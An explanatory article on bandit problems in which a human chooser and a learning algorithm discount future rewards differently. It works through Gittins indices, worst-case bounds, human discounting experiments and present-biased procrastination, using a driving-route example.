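# When a bandit algorithm and the person it works with value near-term and long-run rewards differently

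## What is a bandit problem, and how can a person and an algorithm want different things from it?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options of unknown value, in which each choice yields a reward and some information about the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. Medical trials were the original application, as Slivkins recounts in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). A doctor has to treat the current patient while also finding out which drug works best for future patients. A news site picking a headline and a shop setting a price face the same kind of problem.

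Most of the theory lets an algorithm make every choice, but in practice a person often makes the final one. *I pick you choose* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2022) considers a driving app that suggests a few routes to a driver, who then picks one. Like the app, the driver typically wants to learn the best route from past trips, but may pick with a different objective, for instance by being "more or less myopic about exploiting near-term rewards". A myopic chooser gives little weight to future reward. Only the abstract of this workshop paper appears to be public. It mentions theoretical results for several models of the human objective, and experiments that vary the driver's objective and the number of routes suggested, but it includes no numerical results.

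A person may want to explore either more or less than the algorithm does. A driver who is late for work will take the familiar road even when the app would benefit from testing the new one. A driver who has just moved to town may want to try side streets more often than the app suggests them.

### Arms, rewards and regret

In the standard bandit problem, a chooser picks one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. Picking an arm is called pulling it. Each arm a has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, with mean μ(a), and every pull draws a fresh reward from that distribution. The chooser does not know the means at the start and sees only the reward of the arm just pulled. For example, a driver who takes the motorway does not find out how long the back road would have taken.

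That last condition creates a conflict between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means pulling an arm that currently looks worse, to learn more about it. A chooser who only exploits may never discover a better arm, while one who only explores never uses what it learns.

The usual score is regret, the reward lost over all rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. If μₘₐₓ is the mean of the best arm and aₜ the arm pulled in round t, then

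R(T) = Σ (μₘₐₓ − μ(aₜ)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

The formula uses means, so a freak traffic jam on the best route delays the driver but adds no regret. How regret grows with T matters most. If it grows in proportion to T, the chooser is still making the same mistakes at the end as at the beginning. If it grows more slowly, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a bandit has two arms. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.3 every round. The unknown arm has a 10% chance of being the kind that gives 1 every round, and otherwise it always gives 0, so a single pull shows which kind it is. Someone who never tries the unknown arm loses 0.7 a round if it is the good kind and nothing if it isn't, which is an expected regret of 0.07 a round, or 70 over 1,000 rounds. Someone who tries it once and then stays with the better arm loses 0.3 if it is the bad kind and nothing if it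 isn't, which is an expected regret of 0.27 in total, however long the run.

Whether the trial is worth making depends on the number of rounds, T, called the horizon. Over three rounds, never trying loses 0.21 in reward, which is less than the 0.27 lost by trying. Over four rounds, never trying loses 0.28, so the trial is just worth making. The blog post *An exploration of exploitation bias* gives a simpler example with ten buttons and 100 presses. It makes sense to press every button at least once early on, and to press only the favourite towards the end, when no time is left to use new information.

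### Putting less weight on later rewards

A horizon cuts the future off at a fixed point. Discounting fades it out. A chooser with discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, values a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on at

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward ten rounds away keeps about nine tenths of its weight when γ = 0.99 and about a thousandth when γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, only the current round counts, and the chooser is fully myopic. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* also uses "myopic" for machine agents that heavily discount future reward.

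The regret formula contains no γ, so a loss in round 900 counts as much as a loss in round 1. An algorithm built to keep regret low is therefore perfectly patient up to its horizon. Judging a driver by regret applies a standard of patience that the driver may not share. The Gittins index, which assigns a value to an uncertain arm for a chooser with a given γ, shows exactly how much this difference in patience can matter.

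Short horizons and low discount factors are easy to confuse. A driver who is moving away next week has little reason to test new routes, even if she is patient.

### How the standard rules choose

Four rules recur throughout this literature, all based on how many times each arm was chosen and the rewards it produced.

The greedy rule, like a fully myopic chooser, pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward. In the two-arm example, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.1 and the safe arm has a certain reward of 0.3, so the greedy rule pulls the safe arm in round 1. Rewards from the safe arm can't change the estimate for the unknown arm, so the rule keeps pulling the safe arm forever.

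ε-greedy adds a dose of chance. As the survey *Online Learning* (2018) sets it out, the rule pulls the arm that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random arm with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 the unknown arm in the example has a 5% chance in each round, and on average its first pull comes in round 20. The exploration is blind: an arm that has disappointed 500 times is as likely to come up in a random pull as one that has disappointed twice. If ε stays constant, the random pulls never stop and regret grows in proportion to T. Refined versions shrink ε as evidence accumulates.

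UCB, for upper confidence bound, directs exploration at the arms with the thinnest record. In round t it computes an optimistic score for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest:

UCBₜ(a) = average reward of a so far + √(2 ln T / nₜ(a)),

where nₜ(a) is the number of pulls of arm a up to then. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the pulls mount up. Take a horizon of 1,000 rounds and two routes. The first has averaged 0.5 over 100 trips and the second 0.3 over 10. Their bonuses are about 0.37 and 1.18, so their scores are 0.87 and 1.48, and UCB sends the car down the second route, where the greedy rule would have stuck with the first. Slivkins notes that the original version of the rule has ln t in place of ln T, which removes the need to know the horizon in advance.

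Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. It keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward of each arm. According to *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), the algorithm draws one value from each arm's distribution in every round, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the reward it receives. An arm that might be excellent occasionally produces a high draw and gets pulled. In the two-arm example, the draw for the unknown arm is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm tries that arm in one round out of ten on average until the first pull reveals its mean reward.

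None of these rules includes a discount factor, γ. How much each one explores depends on ε, the size of the bonus, or the spread of the distributions. An app can therefore explore more or less than its driver would, even if no engineer chose a γ for it.

### Why a driver and an app might disagree

*A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) points out that people do not necessarily manage the trade-off the way reward-maximising algorithms do. A driver who refuses a test that the app's rule would make may be impatient, meaning that she puts less weight on future trips than the rule does. Experiments are needed to measure how short-sighted people are. A refusal alone does not prove impatience, because at least three other things can cause the disagreement.

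The person may hold different beliefs from the algorithm. *Modeling Human Decision-making* represents what a person already knows as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over the mean reward of each arm before any pulls. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) allows people to be more optimistic about one arm than about another on the same data. Suppose a driver thinks the unknown arm has a 0.02 chance of being good, while the app puts the chance at 0.1. By the same calculation as before, a trial is worthwhile for her only over more than 21 rounds. With ten rounds to go, she declines it even though she is perfectly patient. A fully myopic driver who accepts the app's figure also declines, and an observer who sees only the two refusals cannot tell the drivers apart.

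Noise and habit are another source of difference. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) uses a standard model of noisy choice, the random utility model, in which a person perceives each item's true value with random error and picks the item with the highest perceived value. In a variant, the order in which the algorithm lists the items also shifts her perceptions towards that order, an effect known as anchoring. A noisy chooser can look curious because she sometimes takes the worse-looking route, even though she doesn't intend to learn anything. Habit can look like determined exploitation, as when someone drives the same road every morning without thinking.

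Finally, the driver and the app may define reward differently. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, while the back road always takes 26. An app that minimises average time picks the motorway, which averages 24 minutes. A driver with a train to catch may care more about the bad days and prefer the back road. Both already have full information about the two routes, so neither needs to explore. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) includes this kind of caution in its definition of regret by using conditional value at risk, the average outcome over a chosen share of the worst cases.

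*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a robot helping a person who is trying out ways to organise a desk. If the robot's software treats each arrangement she tries as the one she has decided is best, it will infer the wrong preferences, because she is still finding out what she likes.

### Who controls the choice

How much a difference in patience matters depends on who can pull which arm. In some systems the algorithm chooses a subset of the arms, called a menu, and the person picks from it. Donahue and colleagues call the number of items on the menu k and the total number of items n. At k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and at k = n the person does. Their model covers a single choice, with no learning from round to round, but the same two extremes apply to any bandit with a menu. In between, each side can block some choices. The driver cannot take a route that the app leaves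 out, and the app cannot make her take any particular route that it includes.

When the algorithm only gives advice, it recommends one arm, but the person can still choose any of them. An impatient driver can therefore refuse to explore at all, which she couldn't do if the algorithm limited her to a menu of unfamiliar routes.

A third arrangement leaves the choice with the person but changes her reasons for making it. The literature often calls the party with the long-run objective the principal, since it must work through the choices of others. The principal can pay the person to choose certain arms. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), it offers incentives to an agent who is also learning about the arms and whose rewards it cannot observe. The principal can also use information that the person lacks. Cohen and Mansour (2018), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*,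 also use a driving app as their example. The driver knows that the app has fresher information about delays, so a recommendation gives her new information and a reason to follow it. She might take another road if she thought the recommended one was probably slower.

Work on incentives and information often involves many people. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (2024) starts from apps such as Waze and Google Maps, whose users share what they learn about traffic but miss the chance to explore routes that are not currently the shortest. Donahue and colleagues observe that studies in which an algorithm discloses information selectively generally assume a new person in every round. That assumption changes what myopia means. Someone who makes only one trip gains nothing from what it reveals, so she can ignore the system's future without being impatient about her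 own. A commuter who returns every morning will benefit from what she learns, so if she still declines to explore, the reason has to be her discount factor or something that produces similar behavior.

In the last arrangement, described in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the person asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person sees the reward. Her impatience can no longer block a pull directly, but it still affects her requests, which the robot has to use to work out what she values. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a retrospective by a co-author, mentions two variants: in one the person and the robot take turns, and in the other the robot can either act itself or let the person act.

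## How much does impatience change what is worth exploring?

In the example with a safe arm paying 0.3 and an unknown arm that has a 10% chance of paying 1 every round, trying the unknown arm was worthwhile once at least four rounds remained. We can replace the horizon with a discount factor to find how patient a chooser must be for the trial to be worthwhile.

### The value of one look

Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of s every round, and the unknown arm is the good kind with probability ψ. A chooser with discount factor γ who always takes the safe arm receives a total discounted reward of s + γs + γ²s + … = s/(1 − γ).

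Suppose she pulls the unknown arm first. With probability ψ it pays 1 and she stays with it, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). With probability 1 − ψ it pays 0 and she takes the safe arm from the second round on, which is worth γs/(1 − γ). Exploring is therefore worth

(ψ + (1 − ψ)γs)/(1 − γ).

Only these two plans need comparing, as *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) explains. If the safe arm is the best choice now, it will be the best choice in every later round, because the arm never changes and a chooser who declines the trial faces the same decision in the next round.

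The plans are equally good when s = ψ + (1 − ψ)γs, which gives

s = ψ/(1 − γ(1 − ψ)).

This is the Gittins index of the unknown arm, the sure payoff per round that would leave the chooser indifferent between the two arms. She should explore if the safe arm pays less than the index and stay with the safe arm if it pays more. For ψ = 0.1 the index rises steeply with patience:

| Discount factor γ | Average number of rounds, 1/(1 − γ) | Index of the unknown arm |
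|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.92 |

At γ = 0, the index is the arm's expected reward. At γ = 0.99, a chooser would give up a sure reward of 0.9 for one round to try an arm that has a one in ten chance of giving a reward of 1.

In the middle column, γ is interpreted as the probability that another round follows the current one, so the run lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average. When the safe arm yields 0.3, exploring breaks even at γ ≈ 0.74, or an average run of about 3.9 rounds, which is consistent with the result for a fixed horizon.

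Now suppose that the person has γ = 0.5 and that the learner, meaning the bandit algorithm, maximises a discounted total with γ = 0.9. Exploring is worthwhile for both if the safe arm pays less than 0.18, and for neither if it pays more than 0.53. Between those payoffs, it is worthwhile only for the learner. For example, if the safe arm pays 0.3, exploring is worth 3.43 at the learner's discount factor, compared with 3.00 for the safe arm. At the person's discount factor, exploring is worth 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the safe arm.

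The learner's choice and the person's choice are each right for their own objective. Both are based on the same probabilities and payoffs, so explaining the odds to her again would not change her mind. To make the losses easier to compare, we can multiply each total by 1 − γ, which converts it to an equivalent sure payoff per round. If the person decides, the learner gets the equivalent of 0.300 a round instead of 0.343, a loss of 0.043. If the learner decides, the person gets 0.235 instead of 0.300, which is a larger loss on this measure, at 0.065.

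### Exploration as an investment

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reach the same index by treating the trial as an investment in which the growing asset is information. Their rule for all the decisions they cover, in biology, economics and machine learning, is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate.

Pulling the unknown arm once gives up s − ψ in expected reward, or 0.2 in the example. With probability 0.1, it reveals an arm that yields 0.7 more than the safe one in every later round, so the expected gain is 0.07 per later round, or 35% of the reward given up. Exploring is worthwhile only if that percentage is at least 1/γ − 1, which is about 11% for the learner (γ = 0.9) and 100% for the person (γ = 0.5). The learner therefore explores and the person doesn't.

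The same calculation can be done with totals. The later gains from exploring are worth 0.63 today to the learner and 0.07 to the person. Subtracting the 0.2 of immediate reward given up to explore leaves a net gain of 0.43 for the learner and a net loss of 0.13 for the person, exactly the differences between the two plans above.

Tannira and Bettencourt stress that slow growth in a reward has the same effect on behaviour as steep discounting. On this view, even a patient driver declines to try an unknown arm if she doubts that it is good, because she expects a smaller gain from it.

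They also write that impatience "lowers lifetime payoffs". That is true of the example if one adds up rewards without discounting them, but refusing is the better plan by the impatient driver's own weights.

### Long shots suffer most

Impatience lowers the index of every uncertain arm, but how much depends on the arm's chance of being good. If that chance is 90%, the index is 0.95 for the impatient chooser (γ = 0.5) and 0.99 for the patient one (γ = 0.9), so they will hardly ever disagree about the arm. At 50%, the indices are 0.67 and 0.91. At 1%, they are 0.02 and 0.09, and the patient chooser's index is more than four times the impatient chooser's. As the chance approaches zero, this ratio approaches (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

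The first round with a likely winner makes up for much of what you give up to try it, while nearly all the value of a long shot comes from the rounds after a success.

Impatience can therefore change which arm a chooser explores as well as whether she explores at all. For example, a third arm with an even chance of paying 0.5 every round, and otherwise paying 0, has an index of 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.45 at γ = 0.9. With this arm added and a safe arm paying 0.3, the person now explores too, but she tries the third arm and never the long shot. The learner pulls the long shot first. Both first pulls are exploratory, so counting exploratory first pulls would miss this disagreement. Even if the learner already knew that the third arm was good, it would still try the long shot, because the long shot's index of 0.53 is higher than the third arm's known payoff of 0.5.

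### The index for other arms

In the example, one pull reveals everything about the unknown arm. Most arms are noisy, so a chooser learns about them gradually. The index is still the sure payoff from an imaginary safe arm that would make the chooser indifferent between the two arms. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the principle as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

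Edwards computes the index by trial and error. Pick a candidate payoff λ for the safe arm, and let V be the most that the chooser can gain from the uncertain arm compared with taking λ forever. Then

V = max(m − λ + γ · E[V after one more pull], 0),

where m is the arm's current expected reward and E is the average over what the next pull might show. The zero stands for giving up on the arm for good. If V is positive, λ is too low, and if V is zero, λ is high enough. Halving the interval again and again pins down the index as closely as one likes.

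An arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0, with every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, has an expected reward of 0.5. The recursion gives it an index of about 0.56 at γ = 0.5 and 0.70 at γ = 0.9. With more pulls, the index approaches the arm's average reward because there is less left to learn.

Each index depends on only one arm, but together the indices are enough to choose optimally. Scully and Terenin state this theorem for arms that are independent of one another and change only when pulled. For such arms, a policy maximises the expected discounted total reward if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest index. Without this result, choosing among many arms would require planning for every combination of their possible records.

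In a standard proof that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal, a casino charges a fee for each pull. The fee for an arm starts at its index, which is the fee at which a player who stops at the best moment expects to break even. When bad results push the index below the fee, the casino cuts the fee to the new index, and it never raises a fee again. No player can expect a profit, so the expected reward of any policy is at most the fees that the player expects to pay. The sequence of fees for one arm doesn't depend on the other arms. Since discounting gives early payments more weight, a player pays the most in total by paying the largest fees first. Always pulling the arm with the highest index does this. It also breaks even, because it never abandons an arm whose index is still above its fee, so it reaches the upper limit on expected reward.

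The proof uses all of its conditions. If two routes share a bridge, a trip on one reveals something about the other, and the fees are no longer separate. If traffic on a road changes while nobody in the study is driving on it, its index changes without a pull. The proof also needs each round's weight to fall by the same factor. Present bias, the extra weight that people may put on the current round, violates this condition. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile" for such reasons, but they give several examples where an index rule performs well without being optimal.

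They also work through a case that separates impatience from a lack of foresight. A chooser already has a prize of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first box has an equal chance of containing 14 or nothing. The second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. She may keep only one prize, and nothing is discounted. If she considers only the next opening, she expects to gain 1.0 from the first box and 0.6 from the second, so she starts with the first. If she opens the second after a failure, she averages 11.3 after costs. The boxes' indices are 12 and 13, and opening the one with the higher index first raises her average to 11.4. A perfectly patient person can therefore explore in the wrong order because she doesn't plan far enough ahead.

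### The worst case

In the two-arm example, the learner keeps 87% of its best attainable value when the person decides. In *Incentivizing exploration*, Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) studied paying myopic people to explore and found how far apart two choosers can be on any bandit of this kind.

Take two discount factors, with γ larger than η. Let OPT_γ be the highest expected total that anyone can achieve when rewards are discounted at γ, and OPT_η the highest when they are discounted at η. Then

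OPT_η ≥ ((1 − γ)²/(1 − η)²) · OPT_γ.

The bound is tight, meaning that no larger factor holds for every bandit. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, use the theorem for independent arms whose expected reward may rise or fall after a pull but does not change on average.

For γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5 the factor is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. The theorem values each optimum at its own discount factor, so part of the gap is only a change of units, and the factor doesn't show that impatience can destroy 96% of a bandit's value. A payment of 1 every round is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2 at 0.5. The ratio of the two totals is therefore already 0.2 in a bandit with only a safe arm, where patience can't affect which arm is chosen.

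Multiplying each optimum by one minus its own discount factor removes this effect. The theorem becomes

(1 − η) · OPT_η ≥ ((1 − γ)/(1 − η)) · (1 − γ) · OPT_γ,

and the guaranteed ratio for 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.2. So the impatient optimum is worth at least a fifth of the patient one per round. The guarantee depends on the ratio between the average run lengths, 10 rounds and 2, and the distance between the discount factors can mislead. Factors of 0.99 and 0.9 both sound patient, but the guarantee for that pair is only 0.1. For 0.5 and 0, it is 0.5.

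The worst case occurs in bandits called Diamonds in the Rough, which Han and colleagues define as having one safe arm and an endless supply of unknown arms. The safe arm gives a reward of 1 − γ every round. With probability 1/M, an unknown arm gives (1 − γ)BM every round; otherwise it always gives 0. B sets how attractive the search is, and M sets how rare the rewarding arms are.

With γ = 0.9 for the learner, B = 0.5 and M = 1,000, the safe arm pays 0.1 per round, and one unknown arm in a thousand is a "diamond" that pays 50 per round. A diamond is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 to the learner, so each new arm contributes an expected 0.5. If the arm is worthless, the learner is back where it started, one round later. The value V of searching until it finds a diamond therefore satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.999 × V, which gives V ≈ 4.96, compared with 1.00 for the safe arm. To a person with γ = 0.5,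 a diamond is worth only 100. By the same calculation, she values the search at 0.1998 and the safe arm at 0.2, so she stays with the safe arm.

The person's optimal value is about 0.04 of the learner's as a raw total and about 0.2 of it per round, and the ratios converge to exactly 0.04 and 0.2 as M grows. She loses almost nothing whether or not she searches, while the learner loses four fifths of its value if she refuses to search.

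If the arms' reward distributions stay fixed and a person with γ = 0.5 makes every choice optimally for herself, one fifth is also the smallest share of its optimum that the learner can get. New knowledge cannot make her prospects worse on average, since she could always ignore it. So her expected reward per round from any later round onwards, by her own weights, is at least what it was at the start. The learner gives later rounds a larger share of the total weight, so her choices earn at least as much per round by its weights as by her own.

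A small change in the diamonds' reward shifts the loss to the person. With B = 0.11, a diamond gives a reward of 11. By the learner's weights, the search is still worth more than the safe arm, but only by 1.09 to 1.00. To the person, the search is now worth 0.04 and the safe arm 0.20. If the learner decides, she loses almost four fifths of her value for a 9% gain by the learner's weights.

Few real choices look like this worst case. The learner's run lasts ten rounds on average, so it has about a 1% chance of finding a diamond before the run ends, and nearly all of the 4.96 comes from that 1%. The worst case requires an endless supply of untried options, prizes hundreds of times larger than the safe payoff, and a chooser who cares only about the average outcome. A driver choosing among a handful of routes, the best of which might save ten minutes, faces a choice much closer to the two-arm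 example.

### Do impatient people explore less?

The results above concern ideal choosers. Tannira and Bettencourt add that researchers have observed the link between impatience and reduced exploration in human choice, citing *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006). That experiment does not support the claim, because it did not measure how much any participant discounted the future. Fourteen people chose repeatedly among four slot machines with drifting payoffs while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Daw and colleagues compared three models of how people explore and looked for brain regions that were more active during exploratory choices.

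Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. They gave 82 students a questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $11 today or $30 in a week, and estimated each student's discount rate from the answers. The students also played a game with two slot machines. The first four pulls of each round were fixed in advance, and in some rounds they gave the player less information about one machine than the other. The player then had either one free pull or six. Someone who explores on purpose should pick the less-known machine more often with six free pulls than with one, because there is time to use what they learn. The researchers called this increase directed exploration.

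Students who discounted more steeply showed less directed exploration, with a correlation of −0.30. They did not differ from other students in random exploration, which is the increase in inconsistent choices when more pulls remain. At first sight, both results fit the theory.

The detailed results don't fit well with the idea that impatience reduces directed exploration. Directed exploration was measured as the increase in how often students picked the less-known machine when they had six pulls left rather than one. With six pulls left, where patience ought to matter, the discount rate had no relation to how often a student picked that machine (a correlation of −0.01). The whole effect came from the games with one pull left, where information is useless. In those games, students who discounted the future more steeply picked the less-known machine more often (a correlation of 0.35), which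 made their increase smaller. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may also like risk, and that this hides the effect of impatience in the longer games, but they did not measure attitudes to risk. The students as a group also showed little directed exploration. They picked the less-known machine 51% of the time with one pull left and 55% with six, a difference that could be due to chance.

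The time scales also don't match. The questionnaire asked about delays of between a week and six months, but six pulls on a screen take only moments. A student who discounts money at a constant weekly rate would have a γ very close to 1 from one pull to the next, so the Gittins index would predict almost no difference between patient and impatient students.

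## How else can a person's preference for near-term reward be modelled?

A single discount factor sets a person's impatience over both the next minute and the next month, so it cannot describe someone who is patient about next month but reluctant to give up reward in the current round. She may ignore everything beyond some horizon, put extra weight on the current round alone, or plan as if she could learn only once more. The two-arm calculations below are illustrations, not published findings.

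### A limited horizon

Suppose a person counts the next h rounds in full, including the current one, and ignores everything after them. Taking the safe arm throughout gives her hs. Trying the unknown arm first gives her an expected ψ now and ψ + (1 − ψ)s in each of the h − 1 later rounds. The totals are equal when

s = ψh/(1 + ψ(h − 1)).

She tries the unknown arm if the safe arm's reward is below this threshold. With ψ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the threshold is 0.53, the same as for a discount factor of 0.9. The thresholds match exactly for any horizon h if γ = 1 − 1/h, because substituting this value into the formula for the Gittins index gives the same expression. One pull reveals the unknown arm's type, so only the total weight of the later rounds matters. That total is h − 1 with a horizon and γ/(1 − γ) with discounting, which is 9 in both cases here.

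The match is only approximate for noisy arms. If an arm pays 1 or 0 and every success rate is equally likely at the start, its index is 0.556 for someone with two rounds left and 0.559 for someone with γ = 0.5. The second index is slightly higher because that person might enjoy a long run of successes.

The two models also diverge over time. A driver who moves away in ten days has a fixed end date, so her threshold falls from 0.53 on the first day to 0.31 with four days left, 0.25 with three and 0.10 on the last. In terms of discounting, her γ falls from 0.9 to 0. If a driver instead has a rolling horizon, always looking ten days ahead, her threshold stays at 0.53.

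Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that planning to a fixed end date is time-consistent, while planning over a rolling horizon is not. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out. In their example, an agent that looks two steps ahead can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything.

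A rolling horizon doesn't cause this harm in the two-arm example. Waiting a round doesn't reduce the reward given up to try the arm, and it leaves one fewer round within the horizon to benefit from a good result. Anyone who wants to try the arm at all therefore tries it immediately.

### Extra weight on the current round

*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie's observation that most adults say they would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. A person with a single discount factor would have to answer both questions the same way, because the larger sum comes two years after the smaller one in each.

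Quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows the answers to differ. It gives a reward in the current round a weight of 1 and a reward t rounds away a weight of βδᵗ. The long-run discount factor δ works like γ, while β, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all later rewards. At β = 1 the model reduces to ordinary discounting. At lower values the person has what O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call present-biased preferences, which means that the earlier of two future moments gains relative weight as it gets closer. But a reversal like Ainslie's does not prove that β is below 1, because *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* shows that random variation in discounting can also produce one.

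Take β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a safe arm that pays 0.3. The next round has a weight of 0.45, and all later rounds together have a weight of 4.5. Once a trial has shown which arm is better, the expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 a round. If each round is a day, the person can compare three plans:

| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 0.3 + 4.5 × 0.3 | 1.65 |
| Explore now | 0.1 + 4.5 × 0.37 | 1.77 |
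| Explore tomorrow | 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 4.05 × 0.37 | 1.84 |

Exploring tomorrow looks best, so she takes the safe arm today. If she is naive, meaning that she expects to stick to her plan, she sees no problem with waiting. But by the next day she has learned nothing new, so the three plans have the same values as before and she postpones again. She never explores, even though each day she would rather explore that day than never.

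To find the safe payoffs for which this happens, compare exploring now with exploring tomorrow. Waiting moves the cost of the trial, s − ψ, from a round with weight 1 to a round with weight βδ. It also gives up one round of expected gain, ψ(1 − s), which has weight βδ. She explores now only if the lost gain is worth at least as much as the saving:

βδψ(1 − s) ≥ (1 − βδ)(s − ψ), which means s ≤ ψ/(1 − βδ(1 − ψ)).

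The right-hand side is the Gittins index with βδ in place of γ, which is about 0.17 when βδ = 0.45. When she plans for tomorrow, every round from then on carries the same factor β, which cancels, so the plan appeals to her as long as s is below the index for δ = 0.9, or about 0.53. When s is between 0.17 and 0.53, she therefore plans with a discount factor of 0.9 but acts with one of 0.45.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, analyse tasks like this one, which have an immediate cost followed by an endless stream of benefits. They call delay procrastination only if the person would rather do the task today than never do it. By that definition, she procrastinates at safe payoffs up to about 0.38. Between that payoff and 0.53, she would skip the trial if today were her only chance, but she keeps planning to do it tomorrow.

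The postponement doesn't depend on the exact βδ formula. In the investment terms of Tannira and Bettencourt, waiting one more round is tempting whenever the trial's return of 35% a round is less than 1/w − 1, where w is the weight of the next round. For the person above, this threshold is 122%. Under hyperbolic discounting, an older model with weights of 1/(1 + κt), it is 100% at κ = 1. In a long run of rounds, a naive person who discounts hyperbolically in this way always plans to explore two rounds from now.

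### A person who foresees her own delay

A sophisticated person has the same β and δ but knows that she will be just as biased tomorrow, so she can't assume that tomorrow's self will carry out the plan. She has to work out how long she would really wait. By today's weights, exploring now is worth 0.115 more than never exploring, and exploring after d rounds is worth 0.215 × 0.9ᵈ more. That is 0.194 for a delay of one round, 0.127 for five and 0.114 for six, so she would accept a delay of up to five rounds rather than explore now.

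Her only consistent plans repeat every six rounds. For example, she might plan to explore in round 3, or in round 9 if she misses that, or in round 15 if she misses both. In round 3 she explores because she knows that skipping the trial would mean waiting six rounds. In rounds 1 and 2 she puts it off because round 3 is close enough to wait for. Under the solution that O'Donoghue and Rabin use, she explores in one of the first six rounds, but the theory doesn't determine which.

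Foresight greatly reduces regret. The sophisticated person loses an expected 0.07 in each of at most five rounds of delay, plus 0.27 for the trial, for a total of at most 0.62. Over 1,000 rounds, the naive person loses 70, the same as someone who never explores.

A person can also be partly naive, expecting to be biased in the future but underestimating the bias. Suppose her β is always 0.5, but she believes it will be 0.54 from tomorrow. With a β of 0.54 she would tolerate a delay of at most four rounds, so she expects to explore within five rounds. Today she is willing to accept a five-round delay, so she waits. She reasons the same way every day, so this small misjudgement makes her postpone exploring forever. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, there is an environment in which the person postpones forever.

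Experience could correct the mistake. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) model a naive agent who faces the same problem repeatedly and each time plans on the assumption that she will do what she did last time. In a problem with T periods, she behaves like a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 repetitions. A driver who notices that she has never tried the new road would compare trying it now with never trying it, and would try it. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that such learning is slow in real life and does not carry over from one situation to the next.

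### When a deadline or a commitment helps

Two drivers face a safe payoff of 0.3. One is naive, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and the other has an ordinary discount factor of 0.45. Both take the safe road every day, and their choices would also match at any other safe payoff, so an app can't distinguish them from these choices alone.

Now suppose the app offers the unknown road today only. The present-biased driver can no longer plan to try it tomorrow, so she compares 1.77 with 1.65 and takes it today. The consistently impatient driver compares 0.40 with 0.55 and stays on the safe road, so the deadline doesn't help her. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) point out in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* that removing choices never helps an agent whose preferences are consistent over time, because she could always have ignored the options that were removed.

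The deadline benefits the present-biased driver by her own standards as well as by the app's. Without it, she would never have tried the road, and every day she preferred trying it to never trying it. A later deadline also works, but given a week, she waits until the last day to try the road and loses an expected 0.07 in reward for each day of delay.

A commitment is a promise that she can't break, such as booking today a trip on the new road for tomorrow. It can get her to explore at higher safe payoffs than a deadline can. A today-only offer works up to a safe payoff of 0.38, while she would accept a binding plan for tomorrow up to 0.53. Between those payoffs, her preferences today and tomorrow conflict. At 0.45, for example, today's self gains 0.07 from the commitment by her own weights, and tomorrow's self loses 0.10 by hers, so calling the commitment good for her means putting today's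 preferences ahead of tomorrow's.

People who would benefit from a deadline may not ask for one. The naive driver expects to take the new road tomorrow anyway, so she sees the today-only offer as a loss, from 1.84 to 1.77. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that only sophisticated people would want to restrict their own future choices. If the sophisticated driver expects to wait five rounds, a deadline of tomorrow raises the value of exploring for her from 0.127 to 0.194.

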